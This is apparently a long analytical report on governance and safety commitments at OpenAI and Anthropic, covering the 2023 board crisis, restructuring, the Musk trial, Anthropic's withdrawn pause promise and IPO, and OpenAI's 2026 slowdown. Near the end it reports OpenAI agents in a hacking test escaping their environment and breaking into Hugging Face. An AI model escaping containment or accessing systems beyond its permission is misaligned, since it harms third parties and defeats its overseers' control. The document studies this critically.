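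Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had approached had some interest in donating but a "very large appetite for investments". Musk left the board in February. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" and that, without drastic change, it had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google.

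### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a company under the nonprofit that would pay investors and staff a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was now a single-digit multiple.

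The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and staff signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost money. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes a later version of these terms, which advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence to new technology would end.

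Microsoft first invested in 2019 and eventually put in $13 billion. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would refuse if licensing went against the mission. This accurately described the contract, but OpenAI spent the money on computing and soon needed more, and each new funding round gave investors a chance to ask for better terms. One change would have raised the profit caps by 20% a year from 2025, doubling them in about four years.

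### November 2023

By late 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT and grown from about 100 employees to about 770. Its nonprofit board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and any four members could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening.
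- On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dispute concerned a breakdown in communication, and did not involve financial wrongdoing or safety practices.
- On Sunday, Altman went back to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.
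- On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 people signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said that he regretted his part in the removal.
- Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

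The board had the legal power to remove Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. However, the directors could not keep the company running without its staff, who could leave for the jobs Microsoft had offered them. In Hirschman's terms, a credible threat of exit made the staff's voice much more powerful.

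The employees had a large financial interest in the outcome. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. An employee whose shares were worth, say, $3 million in that sale would have had about $1 million at the earlier price, and perhaps nothing if most colleagues left. The purchase was in doubt while Altman was out, and it went ahead after he returned.

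In their letter, the employees gave other reasons. They wrote that the directors lacked competence and judgement and had undermined the mission. They also objected to the board telling executives that destroying the company could be consistent with that mission. The board's statement was true under the documents that investors and staff had signed, but few employees seem to have expected a board to act on it.

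The number of signatures does not show whether employees signed out of belief or financial interest, because those who trusted Altman and those who wanted to sell shares both had reason to sign. People could also see who had signed, which put pressure on those who hadn't. Microsoft said it would match their pay, so leaving would have cost them less than the threat to the share sale alone suggests. Comparing employees with large and small shareholdings would be most useful, but nobody has published such a comparison.

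Another explanation is that the directors handled the removal poorly. They did not give their reasons, so they could not use them to persuade staff. Sutskever testified before the trial that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but employees did not see it in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses at the 2026 trial, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, it might have kept the support of more staff, but it would still have faced the same investors and the same share sale.

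### The 2025 restructuring

The next conflict was over OpenAI's structure. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself, while the nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. Investors had a strong interest in such a change. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), the Japanese investor SoftBank approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI completed its restructuring.

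The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the loss of nonprofit control and could have blocked the plan. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked at the time whether the company now owed investors $26.6 billion. After further negotiations, OpenAI completed a revised plan on 28 October 2025.

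Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the change, compares the old structure with the first proposal and the outcome. Its main findings are these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can remove them; can block decisions on safety and security |
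| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company at closing, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's warrant gives it extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would take growth of nearly 17% a year. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. An independent panel must now confirm any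 announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI.

Whether the Foundation got a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the old caps, but suppose, for illustration, that they limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old structure and would receive $130 billion under the new one. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old structure and would receive $1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant is worth under the new one. The two structures would pay the nonprofit about the same if the total were $1.35 trillion. The Foundation gave up most of its claim on the extraordinary profits that the founders had designed the caps for, in return for far more money if OpenAI is only ordinarily successful.

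The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, valued the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, in effect replied that the Foundation had become one of the best-resourced charities ever and would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation has started slowly, with grants of about $41 million in 2025 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), although it received its shares only in late October.

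### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a detailed agreement with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained similar commitments. The main ones concern control and safety:

- The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It must approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of the business.
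- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. Within a year, a second Foundation director also had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
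- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year.

These are stronger than a voluntary public commitment because the attorneys general can go to court to enforce them. They are also narrower than the control the nonprofit had before. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

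Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At first, seven of eight did. *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of eleven after the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026 to meet the one-year deadline. If the company's directors neglected the mission, most of the people responsible for removing them would be those same directors. The warrant also gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour growth, including when its committee is deciding whether to delay a model.

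Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. They held 74% of the company at closing, so if votes follow shareholdings, holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to agree to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony but adds that the committee's members work part-time and that there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so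 the remark may reveal less than the critics think. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or whether it had any say before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the Musk trial decided

Musk founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. He claimed that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, that the founders had breached it by building a for-profit business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

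OpenAI's witnesses said that Musk had wanted the company for himself. Altman recalled the co-founders asking what would happen to Musk's control of OpenAI when he died. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that, according to Altman, Musk suggested he might pass it to his children. Musk's lawyers concentrated on money. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, thirty times the sum in his journal. Altman supported the same change of structure, though he told Musk in 2022 that he had no shares in OpenAI, so shares alone cannot explain the founders' choices. But Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that, according to Musk's lawyers, Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies that later did business with OpenAI.

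On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. OpenAI argued that the three years had run out before he sued, since his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

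The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. They therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether the founders had breached it, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly, nor did they consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its staff. The judge kept most argument about AI safety out of the trial, so the verdict has no bearing on whether OpenAI became more dangerous when it took investors' money. Musk said he would appeal.

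Both sides overstated the result. The jury ruled only on timing, but OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and insisted there was no question that the founders had stolen a charity, though the court had not decided this.

### Did the mission require the capital?

OpenAI argues that it could not pursue its mission without investors. The emails support much of this. Sutskever foresaw the cost in 2017, donors had given less than $140 million by OpenAI's count, and Musk himself thought that even several hundred million would not be enough. Competition increased the need for capital, because a laboratory with a fraction of Google's computing power would probably have had little influence on how anyone built AGI. A company that intends to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep raising money.

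The claim that the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier is the weaker step. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A smaller nonprofit could have tested other companies' models or published safety research for far less than $10 billion. The founders had reasons to doubt that this would be enough, but it would also have given them neither shares nor a leading role.

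The need for capital also does not explain every change OpenAI proposed. In December 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep some control, and SoftBank still approved its $22.5 billion investment. OpenAI did remove the caps on investors' profits, and investors might have refused to pay otherwise. But they were willing to fund a company whose safety committee could stop a release, so OpenAI could raise the money while the nonprofit kept at least that power.

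## Anthropic: a promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a part. Anthropic soon needed the same chips and kinds of investor as OpenAI. In September 2023 it tried to limit the pressure this created by publishing the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in which it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

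### What Anthropic promised

The RSP is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no outside body can enforce. In the first version, Anthropic described capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. For each threshold, it required safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's controls.

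Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the next, more dangerous kind. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

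Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the threat of a pause would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and that other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments to act. Anthropic was counting on government action for the safeguards at the highest levels, because it already doubted that one company could manage them alone.

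Anthropic also gave itself an exception to the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The promise to pause therefore depended on what competitors did for sixteen months before Anthropic withdrew it, but the exception was in a footnote and many people still thought the promise was firm.

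### Changes before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) record the main changes:

- In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late and said that the shorter deadline led to rushed work.
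- In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It also added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states to develop weapons.
- On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

The March change led to a dispute two months later. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by that point, and critics noticed that it had not fully done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date and that it had published general thresholds for ASL-4, but it hadn't published the detailed warning tests it had promised. It had also said little about dropping the promise. Anthropic explained the decision in the changelog, but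 its website summary mentioned only a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds.

Anthropic had plausible reasons for these changes. It argued that few employees could steal a model, whereas one trick for getting round the safeguards could help many users. It also made the cautious decision to activate ASL-3 without being sure that Claude Opus 4 needed it. However, it narrowed the security standard only eight days before the release that put the standard into effect. If Anthropic had only been learning from experience, its revisions should have tightened the rules about as often as they loosened them. The new weapons threshold tightened them, but most of the notable changes loosened them.

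### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund compared the old and new texts, and these are the main differences:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
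| Safeguards that fall behind | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic starts with strict rules and may relax them | Anthropic starts with looser rules and tightens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of a model by a foreign state | Stronger security required at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
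| AI that can do a junior researcher's job at Anthropic | A written case that risks are acceptable | No such threshold; a similar case is recommended at a higher one |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |
| Future work | Safeguards that Anthropic must have in place | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

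Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Some of its remaining promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety and delay if necessary. If a rival finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

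Suppose three companies are level, and Anthropic and one rival are careful but the other rival is not. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and cannot show that every rival is safe. A company is under most pressure to cut corners in a close race like this, with one careless competitor. Even if all three were careful, they might not be able to prove it to one another.

The Risk Reports add substantive requirements. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when it considers a risk high in absolute terms. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In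 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

Since July, Anthropic has defined a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the use of AI in research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic specified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This definition was still in force on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

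Anthropic has made good progress on the Roadmap so far, although it largely judges that progress itself. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that would find ways round its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, nearly three months early.

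### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that one careful company could not keep the world safe by stopping while others continued. It said the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

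In Gan's race model, rivals slow down only partly when one company does, which gives this some support. But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic also assumes in its argument that the world is safer with the company at the frontier. OpenAI's founders made a similar assumption about themselves in 2015, and people who own shares in a company have a financial reason to believe this about it.

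The second problem was scientific. Anthropic had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Two weeks before version 3.0, it wrote that ruling out the junior-researcher threshold for its latest model was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

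Uncertain test results are a good reason to redesign the thresholds or leave a wider margin for error, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company can still come to believe the danger is too great.

Anthropic also cited politics and the difficulty of achieving the highest safeguards. The United States government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety proposals had made little progress in Washington. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard that would protect a model from the most capable states, and concluded that meeting it was "currently not possible". Companies would probably need help from the national security services to do so.

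Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, and argue that if only regulation can solve it, as Anthropic's own reasoning implies, the company should have campaigned harder for regulation. Anthropic has since circulated a draft AI bill in Congress. Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability.

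### What staff had said about the promise

Critics were angrier about how Anthropic had described the old policy than about the new one. In 2023 someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. After the change, according to Semafor, a board member said the new system was meant to avoid tying the company to the mast.

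Hubinger has since said that he was explaining where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. The text did allow revisions, but a reader who learned that the conditions for a pause were clear would hardly have guessed that the company could remove them. Habryka's account is one person's memory of private conversations, though Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supports much of it. Thomas wrote that many staff, including him, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

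The impression probably helped Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas thought staff probably had used it to dismiss critics, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the claim about voluntary commitments, because Anthropic had wanted governments to turn them into law.

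This does not prove bad faith. Thomas said that nobody had settled what a "commitment" meant in a document everyone expected to change, and that early versions contained "huge decision-critical ambiguities". Staff may have believed what they said, and believing it made it easier to work there. Anthropic had less excuse for leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected for so long. Thomas recalled that discussions of something like version 3.0 were widely accessible to staff in January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it.

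### Did the promise constrain anything?

A company keeps a promise when breaking it would cost more than keeping it. If breaking its word would cost Anthropic $1 billion (an invented figure) in lost recruits, customers and goodwill, it would build a promised safeguard that costs $200 million but would not accept a promised pause that costs $20 billion.

To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. The company credits the policy with pushing it to build them and says the cost was reasonable. The promise affected what Anthropic built, but the company never paused under the policy and gave up the promise before it had to accept a long and expensive delay. Growth makes such a promise harder to keep, because each month of delay costs more as revenue rises.

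Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to admit this in February than to break the promise when it mattered. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a similar view. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because a company that must pause when it reports a dangerous result has a reason not to report one.

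The case for keeping the promise is stronger than this suggests. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a wider exception, because the old exception already covered the situation Anthropic described, in which a careless rival gets ahead. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge publicly how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to act. Politicians would have found it hard to ignore a pause, or even an announcement that Anthropic could no longer risk one. Mowshowitz also points out that the old exception applied only if a rival had reached dangerous capabilities first, or was about to, while Anthropic may now reach them first unless it has a clear lead.

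Mowshowitz puts more faith in a company taking a stand today than in its promise to take one later. He credits Anthropic with taking a stand in its dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head in the same month.

### Safety frameworks at other companies

The original policy's clearest success was its influence on other companies and on governments. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. By February 2026 eleven other companies had one. California, New York and the European Union then drew on the idea in their rules for frontier developers.

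The frameworks are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken largely from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Any company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every point. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague document may still be careful in practice.

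Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. Many wrote that they "may consider" a pause. Anthropic therefore did not start this trend, although its withdrawal makes it easier for others to follow. The study scored Anthropic before version 3.0 of its policy was released.

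Legal penalties could also discourage clear promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less. The fine is tiny compared with a frontier company's revenue, so lawyers may worry about it more than executives do. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, which leaves the RSP voluntary.

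### The share offering

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, fourteen weeks after it dropped the promise (Anthropic, 2026). A firm commitment to stop building its main product would have been awkward to explain to investors. But staff were discussing the new approach by January 2025, so the listing is unlikely to be the only reason Anthropic dropped the promise.

The shares began trading on 19 November. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the public offering raised a record $81.3 billion. That figure excludes the private sale and probably the extra shares that banks usually have an option to buy. Nolan puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

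In the prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that its safeguards might prove inadequate, that it might fail to identify which capabilities needed restricting, and that people might get around its limits. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to sue later, so they are weak evidence of how cautious the company will be. They do warn investors that safety could reduce their returns.

Each co-founder owns shares worth more than $20 billion. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion in total, an average of nearly $44 million each. If that total includes the founders, the average for everyone else is below $18 million, which is still enough to change how someone feels about a delayed launch. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

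Anthropic had expected this kind of pressure. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public or reward them for serving it. Anthropic therefore created a trust of five people with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, who can appoint four of the company's seven directors.

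The trustees have only indirect power over any particular model. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a model is safe enough, and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The trustees can replace a majority of the board, which could then replace the chief executive, but this would be slow in the week before a launch. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly.

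The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the Trust. This would take a majority of shareholder votes and the agreement of all seven co-founders, so any one founder could block it. If the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts in full here, the seven could dissolve the Trust without anyone else's support. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might side against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model.

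### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers wanted AI to develop much more slowly and others wanted it to develop faster, so they shared a distrust of Anthropic more than a view of what it should do.

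On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, among them Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement. Nolan reports that prominent safety researchers who once saw Anthropic as an ally now see it as a threat.

Anthropic defends itself by saying it has started a "race to the top". Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can make safety something its rivals have to compete on. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

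The spread of safety frameworks is good evidence that companies copy one another, and they can copy a retreat too. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still influence others when it is behind, though less strongly. The disagreement is largely about how much safety Anthropic would lose by giving up the lead, which nobody has measured.

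Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

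Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although Tallarita had warned that investors would punish a decision that put safety before profit. Investors may have thought that a safer model would be worth more, or that a company able to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead. One morning's trading does not show which, and a longer delay with a rival close behind would be a harder test of the warning. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Six weeks and a higher share price do not meet that standard, but Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

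## OpenAI: launch dates, safety tests and the 2026 calls for a slowdown

OpenAI had delayed one model and cancelled another in 2026 before Anthropic announced its six-week wait. Two years earlier, OpenAI staff had accused the company of rushing safety tests to keep a launch date. Competition did not ease in between, so something else must have made OpenAI slow down.

### The GPT-4o launch and the computing-power pledge

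In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which was supposed to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never come close to receiving that share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

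Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company grew, because the pledge was for a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then, the team was due 20, which would be only 2% of the total once OpenAI had 1,000. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule, so the team's requests had to compete with products that were bringing in customers. Managers could break the pledge by refusing one request at a time, without anyone deciding to break it.

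OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could talk and interpret images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began. The testers had about a week to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, persuade people too effectively, or act too independently. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the Post. A member of the team responsible said a week had been long enough to finish the tests but that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The company denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

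OpenAI later rated GPT-4o a medium risk, the highest level at which it then allowed a release, so the rushed tests may have produced the right result. But the leaders who had set the date also had to decide whether the results justified moving it, and the board's only power was to overrule them. With the party already arranged, an ambiguous result was unlikely to delay the launch.

### The pause of August 2026

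OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, similar to Anthropic's RSP. OpenAI loosened it in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But the framework still required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reached the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security standards, as Fortune (2026) explained in July.

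That month, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own posts confirm that it then paused some training, though the risk rating was only part of the reason:

- Straight after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
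- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and added that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.
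- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it gave Astra a firm Critical rating and judged that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September, it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations received it first and that paying customers were to follow within days.

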